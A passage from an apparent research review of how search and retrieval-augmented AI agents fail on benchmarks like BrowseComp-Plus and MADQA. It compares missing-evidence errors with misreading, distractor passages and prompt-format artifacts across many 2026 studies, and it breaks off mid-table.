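Some utilization gaps occurred in runs that had only part of the gold set, including 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's. Kimi K2.6 had every gold document in 71.4% of its utilization gaps, the highest share of the six agents. These runs made up about 37% of all its errors, and the equivalent figure for each of the other agents was below 35%. Every agent was therefore missing at least one gold document in most of its errors. This supports missing evidence as the cause of those errors less strongly than it seems to, because each gold document contains the answer and one may be enough.

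Liu and colleagues also counted runs that ended without an answer as errors, classifying each by its search results. If you count only the runs that produced an answer, retrieval gaps fall from 48.0% to 24.4% of Kimi K2.6's errors and from 56.9% to 39.0% of Tongyi DeepResearch's. So most of the wrong answers these two agents gave came after the agent had found a gold document.

Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer in 38% of its runs, nearly always because the material it had collected no longer fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The percentages in the paper imply that, of about 315 unfinished runs, roughly 195 had found no gold document and 120 had. Most therefore do not fit Liu and colleagues' explanation for the drop in the agent's retrieval gaps, which is that these runs had often already found gold evidence.

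Those 120 runs, about 30% of Tongyi DeepResearch's errors, are probably the clearest cases in the study where surplus material caused the error. Some of the other 195 might have found the answer if useless results had not filled the space first. So irrelevant documents can also cause retrieval gaps, which the two categories don't capture.

A document also counts as retrieved if it only appears among the five results, where the agent sees at most 512 tokens of it. Chen and colleagues calculated that the first 512 tokens of the gold documents contain the answer for 86.5% of the questions. For the other 13.5%, an agent could retrieve every gold document and still not see the answer unless it opened one. Most agents in Liu and colleagues' study opened only one or two documents per question. In a separate test, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% with a tool for opening documents. So in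 some errors that look like poor use of evidence, the agent never saw the relevant text.

This definition matters more in Hsu and colleagues' system, which stores up to 1,000 results from each search outside the prompt and shows the agent only a few excerpts at a time. GPT-5.5's searches returned 94.4% of the gold documents. The agent saw excerpts from 72.9% and opened or cited 56.1%. If the stored results count as retrieved, almost no evidence is left to find and nearly every error is a utilization gap, but if only the excerpts count, more than a quarter of the gold documents never reached the model.

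### The same question, with and without the evidence

Comparing agents on the same question removes differences in question difficulty. On 366 of the 830 questions, some of Liu and colleagues' six agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. On these questions, agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for agents that did not.

This is the strongest evidence that missing documents cause errors, though about a quarter of the runs that had gold evidence still failed. The comparison also doesn't show why one agent found the document and another didn't. Gold documents contain the answer, so an agent may retrieve one partly because it already suspected the answer and searched for it by name.

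How often this happens depends on the model. With no search tool, GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions and o3 answered 19.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that both may have seen BrowseComp in training. At least two of the models in the six-agent study did much worse than these without search. gpt-oss-120b scored 3.1%, and Vuong and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch could answer very few of the questions from memory. Vague recollection might still have influenced some of their queries.

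Liu and colleagues also fitted a regression that compares agents only with others on the same question. Differences in recall accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b. The rest presumably includes better reading, better judgment about candidates and a greater ability to finish. On average, the correct agents made 14 fewer searches than the incorrect ones, and their gold recall was 54 points higher. An agent that can't find the answer keeps searching, so long searches are probably more a result of failure than a cause.

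### Searching on after the evidence has arrived

Useful results tend to come early. Liu and colleagues divided each run into episodes. An episode is one search plus any documents the agent opened before the next search. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence document. After an agent found its first gold document, 57.9% to 74.0% of later episodes added nothing new.

Some of those searches may have been worthwhile. An agent can learn something by checking its answer and finding only documents it has already seen, and useful pages without a label aren't counted. But failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, and nearly all of the extra length came after the agent last found new evidence.

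Liu and colleagues estimate from this pattern that stopping every run after 20 episodes would keep 86.3% to 92.4% of each agent's accuracy. They assume that an agent forced to stop early would give the same answer it gave at the end of its full run, so the real figure would be lower. A limit on searches would save money, but it would not help the many failed runs that never found a gold document, which need different queries.

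The extra searches take up space in the prompt. Search snippets made up 66% to 85% of the text in the agents' prompts, while documents they had opened made up 2% to 16%. To save space, Vuong and colleagues designed their search software to rank 300 candidate passages, return only the best short excerpt from each of the top ten, and replace any excerpt the agent has already seen with a brief reference.

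With this software, Tongyi DeepResearch reached 80% accuracy in Vuong and colleagues' test, compared with 52.2% in the six-agent study. The two studies used different judges, and the software also finds more evidence, so we can't attribute the whole difference to shorter prompts. The comparison weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval gaps come from the agents' queries and not from the search tool. They base this conclusion on a 26-point difference in gold recall between agents using the same tool. The queries explain the differences between agents, but a better tool might still have found the missing documents with the same queries.

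### Answers that are wrong only in format

Some errors may have nothing to do with evidence. Liu and colleagues scored how closely the characters in each wrong answer matched the reference answer, from 0 to 1. They call an error "subtle" at 0.85 or above, where the two differ only in things like punctuation, and a "format" error between 0.6 and 0.85, where extra text surrounds the right content. Together, these made up 19.9% of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers, 18.6% of GLM 5.1's and 17.7% of Qwen3.5's. They expect that tidying up the answers would fix about that share of errors.

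This is probably too optimistic, because string similarity doesn't measure meaning. The years 1987 and 1978 have a similarity of 0.75 on a standard version of the measure, so an answer with the wrong year could count as a format error. The judge was also a language model, and such judges usually accept differences in capitalization. Even if all these answers were right, Kimi K2.6's accuracy would rise by only about six points.

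### Giving the reader the evidence directly

Liu and colleagues also ran an oracle test, in which they gave GPT-4o the labeled documents instead of search tools. It answered 87.5% of questions correctly with all the evidence documents and 87.4% with only the gold documents.

The six agents averaged 59.5%, 28 points below GPT-4o's score with perfect search. Search alone may not explain the gap, because GPT-4o was not one of the six agents, so both the search and the reader changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the 28 points as a combined limit for search and reading.

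Chen and colleagues' test is cleaner because it compares each model with itself. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it searched with the embedding model and 93.5% when it received all the evidence documents. Qwen3-32B, a much weaker agent that averaged fewer than one search per question, went from 10.4% to 83.3%. In 50 of its remaining errors, the documents were too long for its context window, and without those questions it would have scored about 89%. Giving the models all the evidence documents narrowed the gap between them from 25 points to about 10.

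These results make it unlikely that the models simply can't read the evidence. But they don't show how much of the improvement comes from supplying missing documents, because the oracle prompt also removes all the irrelevant ones. If every page in the prompt relates to the correct answer, the agent doesn't have to choose among candidates and only needs to find the name.

That probably explains why the gold documents alone did as well as the full evidence. In the bread example, a reader with only the publication's page can copy the title without confirming anything about the authors. An agent searching 100,000 documents needs the rest of the evidence to rule out other candidates.

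Liu and colleagues also conclude from the 0.1-point difference, about one question in 830, that distractors in the evidence set don't hold the reader back. But the extra documents in that set aren't distractors, because annotators chose them to support the clues, and there are only about three per question. In a real run, Kimi K2.6 saw an average of 60.5 different documents per question, many of them there because they resembled the answer without being it. The test suggests that GPT-4o can cope with about twice as much text when all of it is relevant, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when most of the text is irrelevant.

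The remaining 12.5% is also not purely a reading problem. *FineVerify* (2026) identifies 10 faulty questions in a subset of 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, including some with inconsistent evidence and some with more than one valid answer. If the subset is typical, about 5% of the benchmark is faulty. The official scoring would mark a different valid answer wrong, even if the agent searched and read well.

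### Reports instead of short answers

Unlike a short answer, a report can include some of the necessary facts and miss others. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested whether better search leads to more complete reports. They divided the ideal report into nuggets, the individual facts that human assessors wanted it to include, and measured the share that each report covered with a suitable citation. They combined 15 search set-ups with several ways of writing the report, always with the same Llama model.

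For the simplest method, which searches once and then writes, search quality correlated strongly with coverage (0.81) on 19 topics that required reading news in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The measure of search quality rewards a ranking for placing new nuggets near the top and gives less credit for repeating them. Coverage was 44.9% with plain BM25 and 61.1% with the best search set-up.

The correlation weakened as the writing method became more like an agent. It was 0.49 with three queries, 0.46 with ten, and 0.29 for a method that reads its results, looks for gaps and searches again. With only 15 search set-ups, 0.29 is not reliably different from zero. Individual topics were also harder to predict than averages, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.56.

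The 0.29 is compatible with the 0.99 in the six-agent study because the two numbers measure different things. Samuel and colleagues scored each search set-up on the user's original request, outside the report-writing process. Liu and colleagues scored everything the agent had found over many queries. An agent can make up for a weak search tool by rewriting its queries, so the quality of the tool stops predicting the result even though the evidence matters as much as before. In this case, repeated searching made the results somewhat less dependent on the search tool but did not improve the reports. The repeated-search method covered at most 57.4% of the nuggets, less than the simplest method did with the best search set-up.

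In this study, retrieval scores predicted coverage best when they measured how many of the needed facts the documents contained. On individual news topics, a score that counted only whether documents were useful to the topic had almost no correlation with coverage, between −0.02 and 0.14. Ten documents that all state the same fact can score well for relevance and still lack most of the facts the report needs.

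The one exception was a test that used videos of major news events, where better search was associated with lower coverage but also more accurate statements. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew about these events and used the videos mainly to check its facts.

### Where the diagnosis applies

Missing evidence is the larger problem on BrowseComp-Plus, and it was also the larger problem in a test on the open web. Liu and colleagues ran four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with a commercial search service, and retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of the errors. In this test, a language model judged whether the agent had gathered sufficient evidence, and any wrong answer without it counted as a retrieval gap. That definition is broader than having no gold document at all, so the higher percentages don't show that search is harder on the open web.

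An agent's main source of error depends heavily on how hard the documents are to find. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus and on two sets of Wikipedia questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On BrowseComp-Plus, the search found no gold page for 42.7% to 46.5% of the questions. On the Wikipedia sets, the agent opened a gold page and still answered wrongly on 48.2% to 60.1% of the questions. Those last figures are probably too high because the scoring used exact match, but the same model was still limited mainly by search on BrowseComp-Plus and by its use of the evidence on the Wikipedia sets.

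Other studies also found errors both in retrieval and in the use of retrieved evidence. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) covers 17 systems that answered questions from document collections. In 35.7% of the wrong answers the system never retrieved the right document, and in 28.8% it had the right page. Among the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of the first kind of failure and the highest of the second. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which uses a Korean web-research benchmark, attributes many failures to mistakes after the agent had retrieved the required evidence, such as assigning a fact to the wrong person or role.

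The most direct challenge comes from *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which experts read 1,243 failed runs from eight models and labeled the earliest decision that led to each failure. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mismanaging the candidate answers. Gaps in search coverage, a separate category, were less common. But Liang and colleagues kept only failures that an annotator could explain from the record of the run. The sample may therefore contain too few runs in which the agent tried sensible queries and never found the page, because those failures are harder to explain from the record.

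The labels also describe different points in the same failure. One question in the six-agent study asked for a state's official bird, and the clues pointed to Idaho's mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighboring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the other clues to fit, and reported the Himalayan monal after 38 searches. An expert would probably blame the early commitment to Uttarakhand, but Liu and colleagues' rule would record a retrieval gap if none of the 38 searches returned a page about Idaho's bird.

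## Giving the agent more results, or only the right documents

Some experiments keep the agent's model and change only what it receives, unlike the test that gave GPT-4o the labeled documents. Giving agents longer lists of results made little measurable difference to accuracy, while giving them only the documents that annotators had labeled raised it a lot. That gain is hard to interpret because the labeled documents seem to prevent reading errors as well as search errors.

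### Twenty results per search instead of five

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* tests two agents on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. One used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was also in the six-agent study, and the other used Nemotron-3-Nano, an open-weight model from Nvidia. Each search returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The agents could open any listed page but saw at most 6,000 characters of it, and they could use their tools for up to 20 rounds before they had to answer.

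The study tests whether an agent can recover from a mistake already in the conversation. The researchers had each model answer the questions from memory and kept one of its wrong answers. If a model had no usable wrong answer to a question, they used the answer to the most similar other question. They put the wrong answer into the conversation as a hint, usually worded as the model's own earlier remark: "My best guess without searching is [wrong answer], but I'm not sure." Other runs had a correct hint or no hint.

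To test longer lists, they kept the wrong hint and raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20.

| Measure | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gold recall | +8.6 | 3.4 to 14.0 |
| Runs that opened a gold page | −1.0 | −7.0 to 5.0 |
| Accuracy | +0.5 | −5.0 to 6.0 |

The longer lists added about 49 distinct pages per question and raised recall by 8.6 points. With about three gold documents per question, that gain is roughly a quarter of a document per question. The agents therefore received about 200 extra pages for each new gold document.

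The experiment is too small to show that the extra gold documents were useless. With five results and the wrong hint, the two agents averaged 41.4% gold recall and 22.5% accuracy. If the new gold documents had been as useful as the ones the agents already had, accuracy would have risen by about 4.7 points, which is inside the confidence interval. The result rules out a large benefit from longer lists but not a modest one. The opening rate is better evidence that the agents didn't use the extra documents, since they opened gold pages no more often even though recall rose.

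The average also combines changes in opposite directions. With 20 results, Qwen3.5 gave the hinted wrong answer 7 percentage points more often and Nemotron gave it 12 points less often. The researchers treat both figures as exploratory. They report the change in accuracy only for runs with a wrong hint, so an agent without one might gain more accuracy.

### Where a gold document gets lost

An agent can fail to use a gold document that its search returned. In the 100-question runs with five results, Qwen3.5 gave the hinted wrong answer ten times. In eight of those cases its searches had returned a gold page, but it opened the page in only three. Nemotron gave the hinted answer 21 times, and its searches had not returned a gold page in any of those cases.

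A smaller experiment controlled these steps directly, using 26 questions for Nemotron and 25 for Qwen3.5, each with and without the wrong hint. In one condition the agent searched as usual, and in another the researchers put a gold page at the top of its first result list. The table gives the percentage of runs in each case, first without the hint and then with it. A "decisive source" contains the passages that settle the question.

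| Agent | Usual search: gold page listed | Usual search: decisive source opened | Gold page placed first: decisive source opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 42 / 31 | 19 / 8 | 38 / 46 |
| Qwen3.5 | 44 / 44 | 24 / 32 | 40 / 36 |

Both agents left the decisive source unopened in most runs, even with a gold page at the top of the list. Moving the page up still raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22 points, more than it raised the agent's opening rate, so the title and preview probably revealed some answers. Nemotron gained 10 points, but the confidence interval includes zero.

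The researchers then skipped the list and put the decisive passages in the prompt before the agent began, but still let it search. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, 57 points better than with the usual search. Nemotron gained 26 points but was correct in only 21 of 51 runs. It had answered 89% correctly when given the same passages without a search tool.

Nemotron's remaining problem was mostly that it didn't stop searching. In 19 of the 51 runs, it used up its rounds and then returned no text, even when asked for a final answer with the tools switched off. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct. Some of this may be specific to the set-up, since the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step thinking and capped the length of each output. The scorer also rejected answer lines in bold type, and accepting them would give Nemotron four more correct answers. Still, better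 search or evidence selection would not have fixed a run that already had the evidence and never answered.

A larger test measured how well these models answer questions when they are given the relevant text instead of having to search for it. It covered 709 questions and four models, and each model got only questions it had answered wrongly from memory. The prompt held up to 3,000 words of excerpts from the labeled documents, always including the answer. Without a hint, Qwen3.5 answered 93.7% correctly and gpt-oss-120b 94.9%. When the same two models had to search in the six-agent study, they scored 55.2% and 38.0%. The two studies used different questions and judges, and excerpts are easier to read than whole documents.

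Nemotron scored 73.2%, so a weak reader still misses many answers that are in its prompt. With the same excerpts, its score fell to 57.2% when the conversation contained its earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, and to 40.3% when a user insisted on that answer and asked for confirmation. gpt-oss-120b also fell to 82.4% with the insistent user, though it declined to answer more often than it agreed. An early guess can therefore cause an error that looks like poor reading. This fits the expert finding in *SearchAuditor* that agents often mismanage their candidate answers.

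### Handing a strong agent the documents it needed

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger agent in *CMASS*. CMASS contains 423 questions from four existing benchmarks, including BrowseComp-Plus and HotpotQA, and its creators checked that a collection of 553 million web documents supports every answer. The first version, from August 2026, had 57 questions. The October version added the other benchmarks and this experiment.

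OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol searched this collection and answered all but 34 of the 423 questions correctly. The researchers then switched off its tools and gave it the labeled documents for those 34.

| Source of the questions | Missed when searching | Correct with the labeled documents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 12 | 12 |
| HotpotQA | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSearchQA (many answers are lists) | 7 | 6 |
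| Total Recall QA (many answers are counts or other totals) | 4 | 4 |

Sol got 32 of the 34 right, and a human check confirmed that the other two were Sol's own errors. So Sol can nearly always answer these questions when it has the evidence. This doesn't mean that search failed 32 times.

If Sol had missed one of these questions, the labeled documents would fix the error whether its searches never returned the right page, it saw the page in a result list but didn't open it, or it opened the page and confused two people with similar names. Because the second attempt succeeds in each case, we can't tell from that success what went wrong on the first. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

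It would help to know whether the 34 failed runs had retrieved support for every "hop", meaning each fact or step that the answer depends on. The researchers could check this because they have labeled each question's hops and the documents that support them. They publish only averages over all questions, such as Sol's 75.5% of hops on the BrowseComp-Plus questions, and keep the hop labels private so that developers can't tune their systems to them.

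Sol was also retrying questions chosen because it had got them wrong the first time. Models don't give the same answer every time, so Sol might have got some of them right by searching again. The researchers could have found out how many by running the 34 questions again with the search tool, but they ran each condition once. They also didn't give Sol the labeled documents for the 389 questions it had already answered correctly, and it might have got a few of those wrong with the documents.

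Sol received about 88 documents per question on average across the suite, many of them copies or near copies of one another. If they didn't all fit in the context window, Sol read them in batches and combined its findings. This is evidence that a strong reader doesn't need a very small set of documents, though each of these documents supported at least one hop. Search results typically contain far more irrelevant material. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, only 38.2% of the documents Sol retrieved had a label.

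As in Vuong and colleagues' test, an agent could find the evidence despite low document recall. On HotpotQA, Sol found 17.2% of the labeled documents but covered 90.2% of the hops. Higher hop coverage didn't guarantee better answers. On Total Recall QA, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B covered 85.8% of the hops and answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, while Sol covered 79.7% and answered 94.1% correctly. Much of that difference in accuracy probably comes from what the models already knew, since Sol answered 86.8% correctly without search and Qwen answered 39.7%.

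### People with and without the right pages

MADQA, the benchmark behind *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, has 2,250 questions about 800 PDF files, and annotators recorded the smallest set of pages needed to answer each question. People got 82.2% of the 500 test questions right when they used the same keyword search tool as the agents, and 99.4% when they were given the right pages. The best agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, also scored 82.2%.

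The paper attributes the 17-point difference to search, but its error analysis suggests that receiving only the right pages also helped people read more accurately. People and Gemini had the same accuracy, but there were 54 questions that only the people got right and 53 that only Gemini got right. In 64% of the people's errors on those 53 questions, the person had misunderstood the evidence. Typical mistakes were overlooking a "not", mixing up dates, and mistaking the person who signed a document for the person who approved it. These errors almost disappeared when people received only the right pages.

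Giving a model only the right documents can correct a reading error without improving the model's ability to read. People are more likely to skim over an important sentence when they look through a dozen files than when they have just the one page. If models behave similarly, Sol may have first misread the evidence for some of the 32 questions it recovered. Of Gemini's errors on the 54 questions that only people answered, 43% came from searching and 43% from misunderstanding the evidence.

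The 99.4% shows that the questions are answerable, but not what an agent would score with the right pages, because the main results give that score only for people. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers built the test. When they chose the 500 questions, they deliberately included 100 that no model had answered, so most models could be expected to level off near 80%, whether they struggled more with search or with reading.

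### More effort, fewer right answers

In *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, a 2026 talk on MADQA at the ICML machine-learning conference, Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues said that the best agents match people's accuracy but are five times less efficient. People got about 50% of the questions right with their first query, compared with about 12% for Gemini 3 Pro, which needed as many as nine steps to catch up.

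To measure how effort relates to accuracy, the researchers sort the questions from the fewest steps to the most. Let y_j be 1 if the answer to the jth question is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ȳ be the overall accuracy. Then:

- D_k = (y_1 − ȳ) + (y_2 − ȳ) + … + (y_k − ȳ), with D_0 = 0
- K = (largest D_k) − (smallest D_k)

D_k is the number of right answers among the k questions that took the least effort, minus the number that overall accuracy would predict. The Kuiper statistic, K, is large when the right answers are bunched at one end of the list of questions ordered by effort. People had a K of 14.6, while the agents ranged from 22.9 to 73.2. For 500 questions and 82% accuracy, K would average about 11 if effort and accuracy were unrelated, so people's accuracy hardly depended on the number of steps they took. GPT-5 Mini had the highest K, with its right answers concentrated among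 the questions that took it the least effort.

As with the long searches on BrowseComp-Plus, this doesn't show that extra steps cause errors. People were also less accurate when they took longer, getting 86% right when they answered in under a minute and 68% when they took more than ten. The agents were poor at judging when to change course, often rewording a failed query where people quickly tried something different. The agents that changed their queries most between searches tended to be the most accurate.

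Giving a model access to everything didn't help either. In one set-up, the model could write code to go through the whole collection and pass pieces of it to copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read more than 270 million tokens this way, at a cost of $850, and scored 70.5%, compared with 80.6% with the ordinary search tool. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also did worse, by 8.4 and 3.6 points. These results show that a model can read far more and answer less accurately, but the set-ups differ in more than the amount of text, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the extra text.

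### One reader, five memory systems

In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) compared five agent memory systems, which store information from past conversations and return some of it when a new question arrives. The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, answered every question, and the prompts and judge stayed the same within each benchmark. Four of the systems were asked for their top ten memories. The fifth, a simple baseline, pasted the most recent conversation history into the prompt up to a fixed length.

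The researchers also recorded the evidence hit rate, the share of questions for which the system returned at least one labeled piece of evidence. Each cell below gives the hit rate, then the answer accuracy, in percent. LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM ask about facts from long conversations, and STALE tests whether the agent notices that a fact is out of date.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM, 500,000 tokens | STALE |
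|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted history | 99.7 / 93.8 | 94.4 / 51.0 | 84.9 / 31.4 | 100.0 / 69.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 99.4 / 89.4 | 99.4 / 71.2 | 96.7 / 58.7 | 99.1 / 56.5 |
| MilaMem | 86.7 / 81.6 | 99.6 / 73.2 | 92.9 / 52.6 | 99.6 / 56.2 |
| Mem0 | 58.1 / 81.2 | 99.0 / 71.0 | 70.3 / 47.0 | 96.8 / 48.3 |
| Letta | 92.2 / 74.2 | 79.0 / 54.6 | 78.1 / 43.9 | 77.1 / 36.4 |

Systems with higher hit rates were generally more accurate. In all four columns, and in the 100,000-token and 1,000,000-token versions of BEAM, the system with the highest hit rate also had the highest accuracy. For the five systems, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the benchmark. The relationship was much weaker on HippoCamp, where the systems used different models and accuracy was almost unrelated to F1. When systems use the same reader, finding the evidence appears to improve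 accuracy.

The order below first place is less reliable. On LoCoMo, Letta's hit rate was 34 points higher than Mem0's, but its accuracy was 7 points lower. Mem0 rewrites conversations as short facts, so it may return the right information in a form that doesn't match the labeled message. The systems also return pieces of different sizes, from a single turn to a whole conversation session. Goel and colleagues therefore call the hit rates diagnostic and advise against using them to rank the systems' retrieval. A hit also requires only one piece of evidence, while many questions need several.

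On BEAM at 500,000 tokens, the pasted-history baseline included some labeled evidence more often than Mem0 did, but its accuracy was about 16 points lower. Its prompts averaged around 122,000 tokens, compared with 1,400 for Mem0. Missing evidence could explain part of the accuracy gap, because the history was too long to fit and the baseline dropped the oldest part. At 100,000 tokens, where much more of the history fits, the baseline's hit rate was 23 points higher than Mem0's and their accuracy was almost equal.

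Long prompts did no visible harm on LoCoMo, where the pasted history used about 98,000 tokens per question and had the best accuracy of any system. BEAM's questions may need more facts from more places, and the reader ran with reasoning turned off, which could make it worse at finding them.

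## What extra passages do to the model that writes the answer

The five memory systems returned different amounts of text as well as different evidence, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the extra text on the answers. A cleaner test keeps the gold passage in the prompt and changes only the text around it. If irrelevant material explains much of the gap between retrieval and accuracy, as Yang and colleagues inferred from HippoCamp, accuracy should fall when researchers add passages. It usually does, but how far depends heavily on the passages. Unrelated text barely lowers accuracy for most properly prompted models. A few passages that are on the right subject but lack the answer can reduce it by ten points or more, especially on questions the model couldn't answer from memory.

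### Random text and the "power of noise"

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. They put this gold passage in every prompt and added others from a collection of 21 million. Some were distractors, defined here as the highest-ranked search results without the answer, and the rest were random.

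One question was who owned the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. According to the gold passage, Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. Given only that passage, the model wrongly answered "Han Solo". It gave the same answer when the prompt also included two passages about the ship's history, but answered correctly when random passages about a novelist and the Android operating system replaced those two.

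Llama2, a small model from Meta, answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when given only the gold passage. With the gold passage right before the question, the best position, adding one distractor cut accuracy to 42.8%, and adding 18 cut it to 37.8%. With the gold passage in the middle of the 18 distractors, accuracy was 18.0%. Adding 14 random passages instead raised Llama2's accuracy to 58.6%, and adding four raised that of MPT, another small model, from 21.5% to 29.3%. But random passages lowered the accuracy of a third model, Falcon, and they lowered Llama2's when the gold passage came first and the random text separated it from the question.

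Cuconasu and colleagues also tested a realistic setup, where the prompt contained search results that might not include the gold passage. Adding random Wikipedia passages to four search results raised Llama2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, and Reddit posts or strings of random words worked as well. They suggested retrieving three to five documents and filling the rest of the prompt with random text.

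That advice has not held up. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results and then read the wrong answers. The original prompt demanded an answer of at most five tokens and let the model reply "NO-RES" instead of answering. The software cut off every output at 15 tokens and sent the prompt as raw text, without the formatting that chat models expect. Llama3 got only 14.6% right with the gold passage alone, because 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders such as a row of underscores. Adding random passages reduced the number of placeholders, so the model appeared to answer better.

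Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the length requirement and the "NO-RES" option. The table gives accuracy in percent, always with the gold passage next to the question.

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
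| Llama3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, adding 14 random passages lowered each model's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Qwen2.5 gained about two points under another wording, so random passages may still help slightly in some cases, but this doesn't justify padding prompts with them.

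Mazuryk and colleagues repeated only the random-passage test with the better prompt. The 14-point loss from a single distractor was measured with the flawed prompt, so some of it could be an artifact too. Later experiments with sounder baselines found smaller but still substantial losses from one distractor.

### Passages on the right subject

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading a passage is. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The score is:

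- distracting effect = 1 − (probability that the model outputs "NO-RESPONSE")

A score near 1 means the model is almost certain to answer from a passage that doesn't support any answer. The score can also reflect a model ignoring the instruction and answering from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use it to compare passages for the same question.

They then paired the gold passage with one other passage, in both orders, and tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With the gold passage alone, the models got 78.5% to 84.1% right. Adding a passage that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, while adding one that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5.

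Some of the passages came from search, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others. One question asked which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The answer in the gold passage is *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude wrote that it was a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but a small Falcon model still gave that film as its answer. A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films did no harm.

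Among irrelevant search results, the higher-ranked ones were more distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that rescores the top results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. The features that make an irrelevant passage rank highly apparently also make it more likely to mislead the reader. Better search may therefore bring the reader more gold passages but also make the irrelevant ones more distracting. The four-case table of search and answer scores can't show this effect.

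Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested larger models (Gemma3-27B, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next-80B) using only distractors returned by search. For each question they retrieved 20 documents and had GPT-5 label them as relevant, distracting or neither. Their random documents were the search results for another question. They also sorted the questions by whether the model could answer without documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models and four question sets.

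| Documents in the prompt | Questions the model could answer from memory | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| One relevant | 86.7 | 61.7 |
| One relevant, three random | 84.6 | 59.2 |
| One relevant, three distracting | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| All 20 search results | 86.7 | 52.7 |

Yeh and Li conclude that accuracy largely holds up if at least one relevant document is present, and that there is less need to filter search results aggressively. That is a fair conclusion for questions the models already knew. On the others, three distractors lowered accuracy by an average of 13.7 points, with drops of 8 to 24 points for every model on every question set. Agents search mostly for things they don't know, so the right-hand column is more relevant to them.

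A model that learned part of the answer in training can use it to judge which retrieved passages are correct. Otherwise it has only the passages to rely on, which may be why research benchmarks with obscure questions show large gaps between retrieval recall and answer accuracy, even for capable models.

### Reasoning models and tool use

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used 11 existing benchmarks, with 2,766 questions in each of four versions. One version was clean, and the others added random documents, an unrelated chat history, or "hard negatives", text that looks useful but isn't. For questions about documents, the hard negatives came with the original benchmarks. For the other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and a filter removed any that changed the answer or gave it away.

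Each cell below shows the score on the clean version, then the score with hard negatives. SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue are question-answering datasets. The retail and airline tasks come from TauBench, where an agent serves simulated customers by calling software tools.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | Retail tools | Airline tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 37.4 | 74.8 / 25.2 | 52.0 / 44.0 |
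| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 67.2 | 63.9 / 26.3 | 53.5 / 38.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 64.3 | 67.8 / 25.4 | 49.2 / 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.4 / 41.5 | 65.0 / 28.0 | 75.0 / 22.2 | 53.9 / 24.3 | 46.0 / 42.0 |

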